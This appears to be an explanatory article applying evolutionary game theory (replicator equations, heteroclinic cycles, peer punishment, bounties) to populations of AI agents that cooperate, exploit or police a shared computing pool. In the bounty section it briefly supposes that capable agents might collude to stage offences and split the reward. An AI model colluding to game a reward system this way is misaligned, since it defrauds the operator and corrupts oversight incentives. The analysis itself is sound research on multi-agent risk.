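# Would cooperators, exploiters and enforcers keep cycling in AI training? Rock-paper-scissors dynamics in populations of learning agents

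## The question and the terms it uses

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when behaviours that earn more become more common. Biologists developed it to explain phenomena such as sex ratios and animal conflict, and economists and other social scientists later adopted it. One of its best-known patterns is the rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which each of three strategies beats one of the others and loses to the third, so when one strategy becomes common, the strategy that beats it can spread. The pattern may also arise among AI agents, since training makes well-rewarded behaviour more common.

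Suppose a company runs several hundred AI agents that share one pool of computing time. The pool works well only if agents do some upkeep, such as clearing out files that nobody needs. Cooperators do the upkeep but take no action against agents that don't. Exploiters use the pool and do no upkeep. Enforcers do the upkeep and spend some of their computing time finding exploiters and restricting their access. At regular intervals the company retrains the agents on their results, and the behaviors that got better results for the agents using them become more common.

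If nearly all the agents are enforcers, exploiters do badly and become rare. An agent that does its upkeep but leaves the policing to others then earns slightly more than an enforcer. Such an agent is known in the literature as a second-order free rider, and in this example it is a cooperator. Cooperators spread, policing lapses, and exploiters do well again. The cycle is complete if enforcers can then gain ground in a population full of exploiters. This is far from certain, because an enforcer gives up some of its own payoff with each penalty it imposes, and a lone enforcer among hundreds of exploiters has many to impose. If the cycle does complete, the population might settle into a stable mixture, keep cycling indefinitely, or swing ever closer to states in which one strategy has nearly taken over. The question is which of these happens, if any, when the population consists of AI agents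 in training.

### Payoffs, shares and growth rates

A payoff matrix lists what each strategy earns against each of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) uses 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw in rock-paper-scissors. Each row below shows one strategy's payoffs.

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
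| paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The state of the population is the share of agents that use each strategy. The three shares add up to one, so each mixture corresponds to a point in a triangle. One strategy makes up the whole population at a corner, one is missing along an edge, and all three are present in the interior. As the shares change over time, the population follows a path through the triangle.

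If agents meet at random, a strategy's expected payoff is the average of its row in the matrix, weighted by the shares. Write xᵢ for the share of strategy i, uᵢ for its expected payoff and ū for the average payoff in the population. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, is then

xᵢ′ = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū),

where xᵢ′ is the speed at which the share changes. A strategy that earns more than the average grows, and it grows faster the more agents already use it. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from separate generations: a strategy's next share is its present share times its fitness (a base level plus its payoff), divided by the average fitness. Subtracting the present share from both sides and letting the steps shrink gives the same equation with the right-hand side divided by average fitness. The division alters the pace of change and leaves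 the path through the triangle as it was.

In a population of 50 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, paper's expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.3. Rock's is −0.1 and scissors' is −0.2. The average is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0, as it always is in this matrix, because one player's win is the other's loss. Paper therefore has a proportional growth rate of 0.3, and its share rises at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 per unit of time. After a tenth of a unit, paper's share is about 0.309, while rock's has fallen to about 0.495 and scissors' to about 0.196. Scissors is declining for now, but its expected payoff equals paper's share minus rock's share, so the payoff turns positive as soon as paper outnumbers rock. This is why the mixture keeps cycling.

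A strategy's invasion rate is its proportional growth rate while it is still very rare in a population that plays another strategy. When nearly everyone plays rock, the average payoff is close to 0, a rare paper player earns about 1 and a rare scissors player earns about −1, so the invasion rates of paper and scissors are 1 and −1. In *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, Topaz (2025) calls this quantity invasion fitness and uses it in a model of people who defend democratic norms, people who break them and people who decline to punish the breakers. He uses the fact that adding the same number to every entry in a column of the payoff matrix does not change the dynamics of the replicator equation. One can therefore set each strategy's payoff against itself to zero, which makes every other entry an invasion rate, so six numbers fully describe a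 game of three strategies.

Cyclic dominance means that at every corner of the triangle, one of the two absent strategies has a positive invasion rate and the other a negative one, with each strategy invaded by the next in a circular order. The six rates can differ in size, and their relative sizes determine whether the population comes to rest, orbits, or approaches a heteroclinic cycle, the closed route from corner to corner along the edges.

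The equation assumes a population so large that a strategy's share can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. In a population of 300 agents, a strategy disappears when the last agent using it switches to another. Topaz simulated finite populations for this reason and found that the norm-breakers kept returning only if he reintroduced strategies that had died out.

A Nash equilibrium assigns each player a strategy such that no player can gain by switching alone. Players may randomise, and in rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium is for each player to choose each option a third of the time. When a population contains the three strategies in those proportions, all three earn the same, so their shares of the population stay constant under the replicator equation. A population that starts with different shares may not reach that mixture. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game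 Dynamics*, give rock-scissors-paper as the simplest example of a game whose Nash equilibrium need not describe the outcome of replicator dynamics. Calculating the equilibrium among cooperators, exploiters and enforcers therefore isn't enough to establish whether the population will reach it.

### Two ways of updating agents

A mixture of one third rock can mean that one agent in three always plays rock, or that every agent plays rock a third of the time. An opponent who meets a random member of the population once has the same chance of facing rock in both cases, but training changes the two populations differently.

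Selection changes the first kind of mixture. The company in the example might delete its 20 worst-scoring agents every week and replace them with copies of the 20 best. The shares would then change even though no individual agent learns anything. Hofbauer and Sigmund present the replicator equation as a description of selection in this broad sense, where strategies may spread by learning, copying or inheritance.

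Gradient training changes the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that serves as the payoff. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into action probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

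The network usually computes a score for each action, which a formula called softmax converts into a probability. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which scores of 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.932, 0.017 and 0.051. If these were the scores for cooperating, exploiting and enforcing, the agent would cooperate in about 93 encounters out of 100 and exploit in about two. Softmax never yields a probability of exactly zero, so a policy can come very close to a corner of the triangle but never reach it.

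A policy-gradient method estimates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise the expected reward, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that raises it. In the simplest case, the parameters are the actions' scores, and the update raises the scores of actions that earn more than the policy's average and lowers the others. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a theorem that, for a single agent in a fixed environment, softmax policy gradient with a small enough constant step converges to the optimal policy. This guarantee no longer holds when the environment contains other learners, because the best action changes as they change. Murphy notes that ordinary policy-gradient methods can oscillate in two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

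Self-play is the purest case of a moving environment, because the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as the same learning program taking the place of the environment. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned this way. More recently, so did the agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learned an online strategy game by policy gradient and self-play, without human demonstrations, and held the top of the public one-against-one ranking over a two-month deployment. Progress is easy to recognise in a game where better players beat all worse ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent whose latest copy favours rock learns paper, and the copy after that learns scissors. Each copy does better against the one before it, but the agent never becomes better against all the opponents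 it has met.

Some training systems combine selection with gradients. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that trains a set of networks in parallel by gradient steps. At intervals, the method replaces a lagging network's parameters and training settings with those of a better one, makes small random changes to the settings, and continues training. A strategy can then become more common in two ways at once, by becoming more probable within each policy and by being used in the policies that are copied.

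### What it means for a cycle to persist

Within one training run, a cycle persists if the probabilities or shares of the three strategies are still rising and falling in turn when the developer stops the run. Users never see this cycle because they get only the final policy or whichever saved copy the developer prefers. The released agent's behaviour therefore depends on when training stopped.

A cycle could also run across successive versions of a model. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare gradient descent on a single agent to the development of one organism. They compare developers', consumers' and regulators' decisions about which models to use, copy or ban to the evolutionary pressures on an organism's survival and reproduction. A generation of strict enforcers might give way to agents that cooperate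 without policing, until exploitation spread and made strict enforcement worthwhile again. Each cycle could take years. Restoring a lost strategy would also be much easier than in nature, because a developer could train a new model to follow it at any time.

Third, agents may keep adapting after release. A language model can change its behaviour in response to what it read earlier in the same session, and operators can rewrite its instructions, without any change to its parameters. Hammond and colleagues point out that behaviour can change faster in these ways than through ordinary training. They also distinguish agents with fixed strategies, where only the actions and surroundings vary over time, from adaptive agents, whose strategies can also change. Only adaptive agents can produce a cycle of strategies without being replaced.

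Evidence about one of these timescales may not apply to another. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), for example, raises the worry that deployed language-model agents might drift towards exploitation if deceptive strategies outcompete cooperative ones. It applies the replicator equation to three types of agent with different objectives, starting from equal shares, and plots on the triangle how those shares change. This calculation shows which of the three given types would spread. That is closer to one model version replacing another than to an agent adapting while it works.

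### Cycles as a risk, and four views of them

Hammond and colleagues name seven risk factors for groups of advanced AI agents. They list cyclic behaviour under one of these, destabilising dynamics, along with feedback loops, chaos and abrupt system-wide changes. Their example is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps running estimates of how much each action is worth. A single Q-learner reaches an optimal policy under modest conditions, but several with partly conflicting interests can cycle and never converge.

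They worry that a cycle can undo a property that a system's designers rely on, though they do not regard the cycle as harmful in itself. Their example comes from auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so everyone does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Paes Leme and colleagues showed in 2024 that automated bidders that keep adjusting to one another can fail to settle on those honest bids, and the auction then loses the property its designers chose it for.

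A shared pool of computing time could fail in a similar way. Its operator might calculate that a stable minority of enforcers keeps exploitation at 5 per cent. If the population cycles instead, exploitation could be almost absent for long periods and almost universal at other times. A safety test run when exploitation was rare would not detect the problem.

It was unclear how far this applied to real systems when the report came out. Hammond and colleagues observe that most work on such dynamics had used small, abstract games and simple learners, and they leave it to future research to determine which concepts from evolutionary game theory fit AI agents. Hammond wrote in *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

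Existing research supports four views of what training would do to a cycle of cooperators, exploiters and enforcers. Some of these views combine technical results published in support of narrower claims, and nobody has argued for those views as a whole.

- Learning agents cycle as populations do, because their updates follow much the same law as the replicator equation.
- Training brings the mixture to rest, because common additions to the learning rule, such as a reward for keeping action probabilities spread out, damp the swings.
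- The cycle stops because one strategy dies out in a finite population, or becomes so improbable in a policy that training hardly ever tries it.
- Trained policies are not the strategies of the model, because a network that responds to what it observes can cooperate with one agent, exploit another and penalise a third.

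## What a cyclic game does to a population: settling, orbiting or ever longer swings

All four views start from a cycle of three strategies, which can lead to several outcomes even before we consider AI training. In standard rock-paper-scissors, a win earns exactly what a loss costs, and under the replicator equation the population orbits the equal mixture forever. Wins and losses need not balance when the strategies are cooperating, exploiting and enforcing. If we assume for now that enforcers can spread in a population of exploiters, which completes the cycle, the outcome depends on the sizes of the six invasion rates.

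### A gain and a loss at every corner

Suppose that agents in the shared computing pool earn these payoffs, depending on whom they meet:

| | meets a cooperator | meets an exploiter | meets an enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| exploiter | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| enforcer | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To read off the invasion rates, subtract from each column its entry on the diagonal, where a strategy meets itself. The cooperators' column becomes 0, 1 and −2. In general, a cyclic game reduced in this way looks as follows:

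| | among cooperators | among exploiters | among enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator | 0 | −l₂ | g₃ |
| exploiter | g₁ | 0 | −l₃ |
| enforcer | −l₁ | g₂ | 0 |

Each column describes one corner of the triangle. Among cooperators, a few exploiters grow at rate g₁, while a few enforcers decline at rate l₁ because policing lowers their payoff and there is nobody to police. Among exploiters, enforcers grow at rate g₂ and cooperators decline at rate l₂. Among enforcers, cooperators grow at rate g₃ and exploiters decline at rate l₃. With the payoffs in the first table, each gain g is 1 and each loss l is 2.

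### Falling and climbing back

Consider what happens to cooperators when the population passes close to the corners. While nearly everyone exploits, the cooperators' share shrinks at the constant proportional rate l₂. If the population stays near that corner for a time T₂, the share falls by a factor of e^(l₂T₂). Enforcers then take over, and cooperators start to grow at rate g₃. The population leaves the enforcers' corner only when cooperators have become common again, so they first have to make up their whole earlier fall. The stay near the enforcers' corner, T₃, must therefore satisfy g₃T₃ = l₂T₂, which gives

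T₃ / T₂ = l₂ / g₃.

Exploiters fall at rate l₃ among enforcers and climb at rate g₁ among cooperators. Enforcers fall at rate l₁ among cooperators and climb at rate g₂ among exploiters. Multiplying the three ratios gives the factor by which a full round lengthens the stay near any one corner:

ρ = (l₁ × l₂ × l₃) / (g₁ × g₂ × g₃).

If the product of the losses exceeds the product of the gains, ρ is above 1. Each strategy then becomes rarer each time around the cycle and takes longer to return, so the heteroclinic cycle attracts the population. If the product of the losses is smaller, the population spends less time near each strategy on each cycle and moves away from the edges.

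This calculation leaves out the journeys between corners. Gaunersdorfer (1991), in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors*, proved that the omission makes no difference in the long run. The stays at corners grow exponentially while the journeys approach fixed lengths, so the share of time spent on journeys shrinks toward zero. She also pointed out that two populations that start almost alike can leave a corner at very different times, which makes it hard to predict which strategy will be dominant far in the future.

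With gains of 1 and losses of 2, each stay lasts twice as long as the last, so the time near any given corner grows eightfold per round. Suppose exploiters make up 1 per cent of the population when it arrives near the cooperators' corner. They take about 4.6 units of time (the natural logarithm of 100) to become common. Enforcers decline twice as fast as exploiters grow, so by then they are down to about one in 10,000, and the stay among exploiters lasts about 9.2 units. The stay among enforcers lasts 18.4. When cooperators have taken over again, the exploiters' share is about 10⁻¹⁶, and they need 36.8 units to become common again. In any actual population, the last exploiter would have disappeared long before their share fell that low.

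### Near the mixture

A population that starts close to the mixture of all three strategies is far from the edges, so its first movements need a separate calculation. Take the symmetric case, in which all corners have the same g and l and the mixture is one third of each strategy. Let p, q and r be small deviations from one third in the shares of cooperators, exploiters and enforcers. They add up to zero, and close to the mixture the replicator equation reduces to

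p′ = (g r − l q)/3,  q′ = (g p − l r)/3,  r′ = (g q − l p)/3.

Multiplying each equation by its own deviation and adding the results shows that the squared distance from the mixture, p² + q² + r², grows at the proportional rate (l − g)/3. The distance itself grows at half that rate. The population also circles the mixture as it moves in or out. The eigenvalues of the three equations express both motions at once:

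(l − g)/6 ± i (l + g)/(2√3).

The real part is how fast the distance grows, and the imaginary part is how fast the population rotates. In *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, Mobilia (2009) obtains the same expression with the gain fixed at 1.

For g = 1 and l = 2, the eigenvalues are 1/6 ± 0.87i. One turn around the mixture takes about 7.3 units of time and multiplies the population's deviation from it by about 3.4, so a deviation of one percentage point grows to about 11 points after two turns. For g = 2 and l = 1, the eigenvalues are −1/6 ± 0.87i. Each turn then shrinks the deviation by the same factor, so the mixture is stable.

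When the six rates differ, the mixture no longer consists of equal thirds, but the outcome still depends on whether the gains or the losses have the larger product. Topaz shows that the two eigenvalues add up to the product of the losses minus the product of the gains, divided by a positive number. They always form a complex pair, so the population spirals outwards if the losses have the larger product and inwards if the gains do. The edges therefore attract the population whenever the losses have the larger product, which is also when the mixture repels it.

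### Why there is no stable orbit in between

A population that leaves the mixture might still settle into a closed orbit before it gets near the edges. Mathematicians call such an orbit a limit cycle if there are no other closed orbits right beside it. The replicator equation with three strategies and payoffs from a fixed table has no limit cycles.

In the symmetric case the proof takes a few lines. Let x, y and z be the three shares and P their product. P is zero on the edges and reaches its maximum of 1/27 at the mixture. Differentiating it gives

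P′ = P × (g − l) × [(x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²] / 2.

The squares are never negative, and they are all zero only at the mixture. If g is larger than l, P rises until the population reaches the mixture. If l is larger, P falls towards zero, so the population approaches the edges. In both cases P moves in only one direction, so the population cannot return to an earlier state. If g equals l, P stays constant, and every starting point other than the mixture lies on a closed orbit. The population then keeps swinging with its initial amplitude, and any disturbance moves it permanently to a different orbit.

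When the rates are unequal, the proof uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, an ecological model of interacting species. Josef Hofbauer proved in 1981 that the ratios between shares in a replicator equation follow equations of this type. Three strategies need only two ratios, for example exploiters per cooperator and enforcers per cooperator, so the state is a point in a plane. Area in this plane can be weighted, and time rescaled, so that as the points in any patch move, the patch's weighted area grows or shrinks at a constant rate that is the same for every patch. States inside a closed orbit stay inside it, so the weighted area it encloses cannot change. Closed orbits can therefore exist only when the constant rate is zero, which happens when the two products are equal. In that case they fill the whole triangle.

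The argument works only in two dimensions, because a loop in three-dimensional space does not enclose a region. With four strategies the state moves in a tetrahedron, and Hofbauer and Sigmund report examples that settle on a periodic orbit and simulations that show chaos. The combined state of two separately learning players with three strategies each also has more than two dimensions. The argument also requires payoffs to be linear in the strategies' shares, as they are when agents meet in random pairs.

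The dynamics can stay simple when a fourth strategy is added. In *Attractiveness of cycles in heteroclinic networks*, Ferreira (2025) studied a "Jungle Game" in which every species beats all those below it, except that the lowest beats the highest. With four species, for a range of parameter values, one drops out and the other three continue in a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

### Where the result comes from

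Robert May and Warren Leonard discovered the ever longer swings in 1975, in a model of three competing species. Jaramillo, Mrad and Stepien (2022), in *Dynamics of a linearly-perturbed May-Leonard competition model*, give its equation for the first species as

m₁′ = m₁ (1 − m₁ − α m₂ − β m₃),

with the other two following in a circle. The numbers α and β measure how strongly the species hold each other back. If β is below 1 and α above it, then near each single-species state one competitor grows at rate 1 − β and the other declines at rate α − 1. May and Leonard found that the swings lengthen when α + β is greater than 2, which is the same as saying that the loss exceeds the gain. At exactly 2 the populations oscillate regularly, and below 2 all three species settle at equal numbers.

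The mathematician E. C. Zeeman extended the analysis to games in 1980. His theorem, as Hofbauer and Sigmund state it, depends on the sign of the determinant of the payoff table with zeros on its diagonal. For the table of gains and losses above, this determinant is the product of the gains minus the product of the losses. If it is positive, every population that contains all three strategies ends up at the mixture. If it is negative, every such population approaches the edges unless it starts at the mixture.

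### Harsher penalties can widen the swings

The product condition has an awkward implication for policing. Suppose that policing always lowers an enforcer's payoff by 0.2 and that cooperators do no policing, so l₁ and g₃ are both 0.2. Exploiters grow among cooperators at rate g₁ = 1, and cooperators decline among exploiters at rate l₂ = 0.5. Enforcers recover enough from the exploiters they catch to grow among them at a modest rate, g₂ = 0.1. The product of the gains is then 0.02.

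The remaining rate, l₃, is how fast exploiters decline among enforcers, and it rises with the severity of the penalty. At l₃ = 0.15 the product of the losses is 0.015, so all three strategies coexist. At l₃ = 2 the product is 0.2, and each stay near a corner lasts ten times as long as it did one round earlier. The harsher penalty does not change any of the gains, provided that enforcers lose no extra payoff by imposing it. When nearly the whole population exploits, a rare enforcer reaches too few exploiters to lower their average payoff, however severe the penalty.

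A harsher penalty also doesn't reduce the exploiters' share at the mixture, because that share has to make cooperators and enforcers do equally well. In this example, an enforcer earns 0.6 more than a cooperator when it meets an exploiter and 0.2 less when it meets anyone else. The two therefore do equally well when exploiters make up a quarter of the population, whatever the penalty. Raising l₃ from 0.15 to 2 only changes the mix of the other two strategies, with enforcers falling from about 65 to 27 per cent of the population and cooperators making up the difference. The numbers are invented, but the same result holds whenever payoffs are linear and a harsher penalty affects only the exploiters it hits.

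### Averages that never settle

When a population spirals towards the equilibrium mixture or orbits it, each strategy's average share over time approaches its share in the mixture. Anyone who needs only the averages can then use the equilibrium and ignore the cycle. This fails when the heteroclinic cycle attracts the population, because each new stay near a corner is long enough to shift the average over the entire history.

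With gains of 1 and losses of 2, the three most recent stays, latest first, have lengths in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, and earlier rounds repeat that ratio on a smaller scale. At the end of a long stay among exploiters, their share of the running average is therefore four sevenths, or 57 per cent. It falls to 29 per cent by the end of the next stay, among enforcers, and to 14 per cent by the end of the stay among cooperators, before climbing again. The mixture would give 33 per cent throughout. Observing for longer does not make the average settle, because the time between its peaks also grows eightfold per round. Gaunersdorfer proved that, in general, the average of all three shares moves around the boundary of a fixed triangle inside the large one. She credits Zeeman with noticing the behaviour first, in unpublished work.

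The same small triangle appears under best-reply dynamics, in which a small fraction of the population reconsiders at every moment and switches to whatever strategy does best against the current mixture. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, proved that in rock-paper-scissors with an attracting cycle, the population itself settles into a loop around this triangle, which under replicator dynamics only the averages trace out.

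Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009) used the softmax formula to connect the time average of the replicator equation to best-reply dynamics. Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share is proportional to its starting share multiplied by e raised to its accumulated payoff. With linear payoffs, the accumulated payoff is the elapsed time multiplied by what the strategy would earn against the average population so far. After a long time, the exponential magnifies even small differences in those earnings, and nearly everyone uses the best reply to the historical average. That average therefore drifts towards its own best reply, much as the population does under best-reply dynamics.

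### What the closed edges do

In most systems of equations, an arbitrarily small change can break a heteroclinic cycle, because a path that leaves one unstable rest point has to arrive exactly at another. Cyclic games avoid this problem because the replicator equation multiplies each strategy's growth rate by its present share. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, so a population on an edge of the triangle can't leave it. With only two strategies present and one of them always ahead, the population has to move from one corner to the next. Small changes to the payoffs affect how fast it moves but not which corner it approaches, as long as all gains and losses keep their signs.

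*Modeling sequential cognitive states via population level cortical dynamics* (2026) applies the same reasoning to brain activity, using heteroclinic cycles to describe how it passes through a series of states. According to the paper, disturbances that respect the closed boundaries may leave the cycle intact, while others can produce different recurring patterns. One of its examples is a May–Leonard system with α = 1.3 and β = 0.8. The gain is 0.2 and the loss is 0.3, so each stay near a state is 1.5 times as long as the one before.

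### A small inflow of every strategy

An inflow of new agents opens the edges. Suppose that the company keeps replacing a few of its agents with newcomers, split equally among the three strategies. If ε is the rate at which newcomers of each type arrive, the equation becomes

xᵢ′ = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū) + ε (1 − 3xᵢ).

A strategy that has disappeared now returns at rate ε. Near a corner, the share s of the next invader follows s′ = g s + ε to a good approximation. Even if s starts at zero, the invader becomes common after about

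(1/g) × ln(1/ε)

units of time, and the population then moves on. The inflow thus puts a ceiling on every stay. With a gain of 1 and an inflow of one in a million, the ceiling is about 14 units, so the stay of 36.8 units in the earlier example could not occur. The logarithm makes the ceiling insensitive to the size of the inflow. Raising it a thousandfold, to one in a thousand, only halves the longest stay, to about 7 units.

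Once the stays reach their maximum length, each round takes about as long as the last, and the population repeats nearly the same wide swing. This is a true limit cycle. It doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which covers only the replicator equation without inflow.

A large enough inflow stops the oscillation. Mobilia shows that an inflow of ε subtracts 3ε from the real part of the eigenvalues at the mixture, so the mixture becomes stable when ε exceeds (l − g)/18. For g = 1 and l = 2, that means replacing about a sixth of the population per unit of time. His example uses g = 1 and l = 1.225, which puts the threshold at 0.0125. At an inflow of 0.001, the shares swing regularly over almost the full range from 0 to 1. At 0.01, they make smaller swings around one third, with a period of about 10, and at 0.02 the swings die out.

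This can happen even when newcomers arrive in unequal numbers. In *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, Toupo and Strogatz (2015) let agents switch strategies at random, but only along selected routes, such as from rock to paper and never back. They found stable limit cycles for every pattern of switching they examined, including at very low switching rates, but did not prove the result for all possible patterns. In their rock-to-paper example, the limit cycle widens into the heteroclinic cycle as the switching rate approaches zero.

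Ecologists have known about both the swings and this effect since 1975, when Michael Gilpin added a constant term to May and Leonard's equations and obtained limit cycles. Jaramillo and colleagues simulated their own version, with random switching between species, and found no heteroclinic cycles even at low switching rates. *High frequency forcing of an attracting heteroclinic cycle* (2023) includes a proof that, in a related system, a small constant disturbance produces an attracting periodic motion whose period grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks.

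Random disturbances limit the stays in a similar way. According to *On designing heteroclinic networks from graphs* (2013), the average stay near a rest point is about (1/λ) ln(h/ζ), where λ is the fastest growth rate there, ζ the strength of the noise and h the size of the neighbourhood that counts as near. *Designing heteroclinic and excitable networks in phase space* (2015) credits Stone and colleagues with this law. In its simulations, stays were shorter near a state with two possible exits.

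What happens to the cycle therefore depends heavily on whether absent strategies can return, which varies between training systems. When training only copies the best agents in a fixed pool, a lost strategy cannot return, whereas entropy regularisation pushes a policy away from dropping any strategy entirely.

The best-known natural cycles occur among three mating strategies of male side-blotched lizards and among three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. When experimenters mix the three bacterial strains thoroughly, two soon die out. But *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) reports that all three survived in the intestines of mice that shared a cage, because bacteria kept migrating between mice.

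## Whether policing closes the cycle

The calculations so far assumed that enforcers can spread in a population of exploiters. In the simplest models of punishment they can't, so the all-exploiter state is stable and there is no cycle. Whether enforcers can spread therefore has to be settled before asking how AI agents' learning affects the cycle. Researchers have found several ways for enforcers to spread, each of which depends on a particular feature of the payoffs.

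### A lone enforcer among exploiters

Most of this research uses the public goods game. Each member of a small group decides whether to pay into a common pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and the whole group shares it equally, including members who paid nothing. Enforcers can then pay to fine the members who didn't contribute, which is called peer punishment. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) uses groups of five, a contribution of 1 and a pot that triples. Each fine costs the exploiter 1 and the enforcer 0.3.

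Suppose one enforcer lands in a group with four exploiters. Its contribution of 1 grows to 3, but it gets back only 0.6, a loss of 0.4. It then spends 1.2 to fine the four exploiters and finishes at −1.6. Each exploiter receives 0.6 from the pot, loses 1 to the fine and finishes at −0.4. Exploiters in all the other groups finish at 0. If agents copy whatever earns more, none will copy the enforcer, because it earns the least.

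The comparison reverses once enforcers are common. A lone exploiter among four enforcers receives 2.4, pays 4 in fines and finishes at −1.6, while the enforcers finish at 1.1. Enforcement can thus defend a population that already practises it, even though it can't get started where enforcers are rare. Shared institutions have the same limitation. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner’s dilemma* (2024) analyses large communities whose members jointly fund a sanctioning body. If the fines are high enough, contributors can hold out against free riders, but only when contributors are already numerous.

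Even an established majority of enforcers is vulnerable to second-order free riders. Under peer punishment, these free riders earn the same as enforcers when there are no exploiters, and more when exploiters appear. Policing is a public good, so it invites free riding for the same reason as the original one. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the pot's growth factor vary with the group's make-up. They found that when payoffs influence copying only weakly and new strategies appear rarely, higher returns in all-enforcer groups make enforcers more common, while returns in mixed groups have no effect.

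In the plain game, the population can move from enforcers to cooperators and from cooperators to exploiters, where it stops. Hauert and colleagues calculated the long-run result for 100 agents who copy successful others and very rarely try a strategy at random. The population consisted entirely of exploiters 100 per cent of the time, to the nearest per cent.

### What a bounty has to cover

The most direct remedy is to reward enforcers for each exploiter they catch. The following model, invented for illustration and not taken from published work, shows how large the reward has to be. Agents meet in random pairs. Cooperating reduces an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Exploiters don't cooperate. An enforcer cooperates and also loses a fixed amount s in every encounter, for example to keep its monitoring tools running. When it meets an exploiter, it loses a further k to impose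 a fine f and receives a bounty r.

| | meets a cooperator | meets an exploiter | meets an enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator | b − c | −c | b − c |
| exploiter | b | 0 | b − f |
| enforcer | b − c − s | r − c − s − k | b − c − s |

Subtracting each column's diagonal entry from the other entries in that column gives the invasion rates. The benefit b drops out because each partner gives the same benefit to all three strategies.

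| | among cooperators | among exploiters | among enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator | 0 | −c | s |
| exploiter | c | 0 | c + s − f |
| enforcer | −s | r − c − s − k | 0 |

Four of the six rates have the right sign for a cycle as long as c and s are positive. The other two impose conditions. Enforcers can spread among exploiters only if

r > c + k + s,

and exploiters decline among enforcers only if

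f > c + s.

The first condition is hard to meet. The bounty has to cover the costs of fining and monitoring, and also the cost of cooperating, because the exploiters the enforcer competes with don't bear that cost. If the bounty only refunds the cost of imposing each fine, the enforcer still earns less than the exploiters.

If both conditions hold, the product of the losses divided by the product of the gains determines the outcome. Here it is

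ρ = [s × c × (f − c − s)] / [c × (r − c − s − k) × s] = (f − c − s) / (r − c − s − k).

The factors c and s each appear once as a gain and once as a loss, so they cancel. The ratio exceeds 1, and the heteroclinic cycle attracts the population, exactly when f > r − k. The swings therefore widen when the exploiter loses more from a penalty than the enforcer gains.

With c = 1, s = 0.2, k = 0.3 and f = 3, the minimum bounty for a cycle is 1.5. The results for several bounties follow.

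| bounty r | enforcers' growth rate among exploiters | ratio ρ | exploiters' share at the mixture | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | no cycle | no mixture | exploiters take over |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 12% | widening swings |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 7% | widening swings |
| 3.3 | 1.8 | 1 | 7% | closed orbits |
| 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.78 | 6% | coexistence |

A bounty paid out of the fine can be at most f, so r − k is below f if fining costs anything. Such a self-financing system therefore produces widening swings, if it produces a cycle at all. Harsher fines reduce this effect without removing it. If the enforcer keeps the whole fine, ρ falls from 1.2 at a fine of 3 to about 1.04 at a fine of 10, and it approaches 1 from above. One side's loss would equal the other's gain, giving the regular orbits of standard rock-paper-scissors, only if fining were free and the enforcer kept the whole fine.

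Stable coexistence requires r > f + k, so somebody outside the population has to top up the bounty. At r = 3.8 the outsider contributes 0.8 per penalty. The subsidy is only about 0.015 per agent per encounter while the population stays near the mixture, because an agent there imposes a penalty in about one encounter in 50. It would be 0.2 if half the agents were exploiters and the other half enforcers. A more serious drawback is that when r > f + k, a penalty leaves the exploiter and the enforcer better off as a pair. Agents that could arrange to share the bounty would therefore have a reason to stage offences. The three strategies in the model are too simple to do that, but more capable agents might be able to.

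The cycle breaks if the company pays enforcers a salary larger than s whether or not they catch anyone, or if enforcers fine cooperators more than s for failing to enforce. In both cases, cooperators no longer gain on enforcers, so a population of enforcers is stable. For the cycle to continue, policing must bring enforcers a net gain when exploiters are common and a net loss when they are rare.

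### Opting out

The best-studied remedy lets agents leave the game. Hauert and colleagues added abstainers to the three familiar strategies. Abstainers stay out of the group project and receive a fixed income of 1, which is more than the 0 everyone earns when all participants exploit and less than the 2 everyone earns when all contribute. In the computing pool, an abstainer would give up the shared machines and work on a small allocation of its own.

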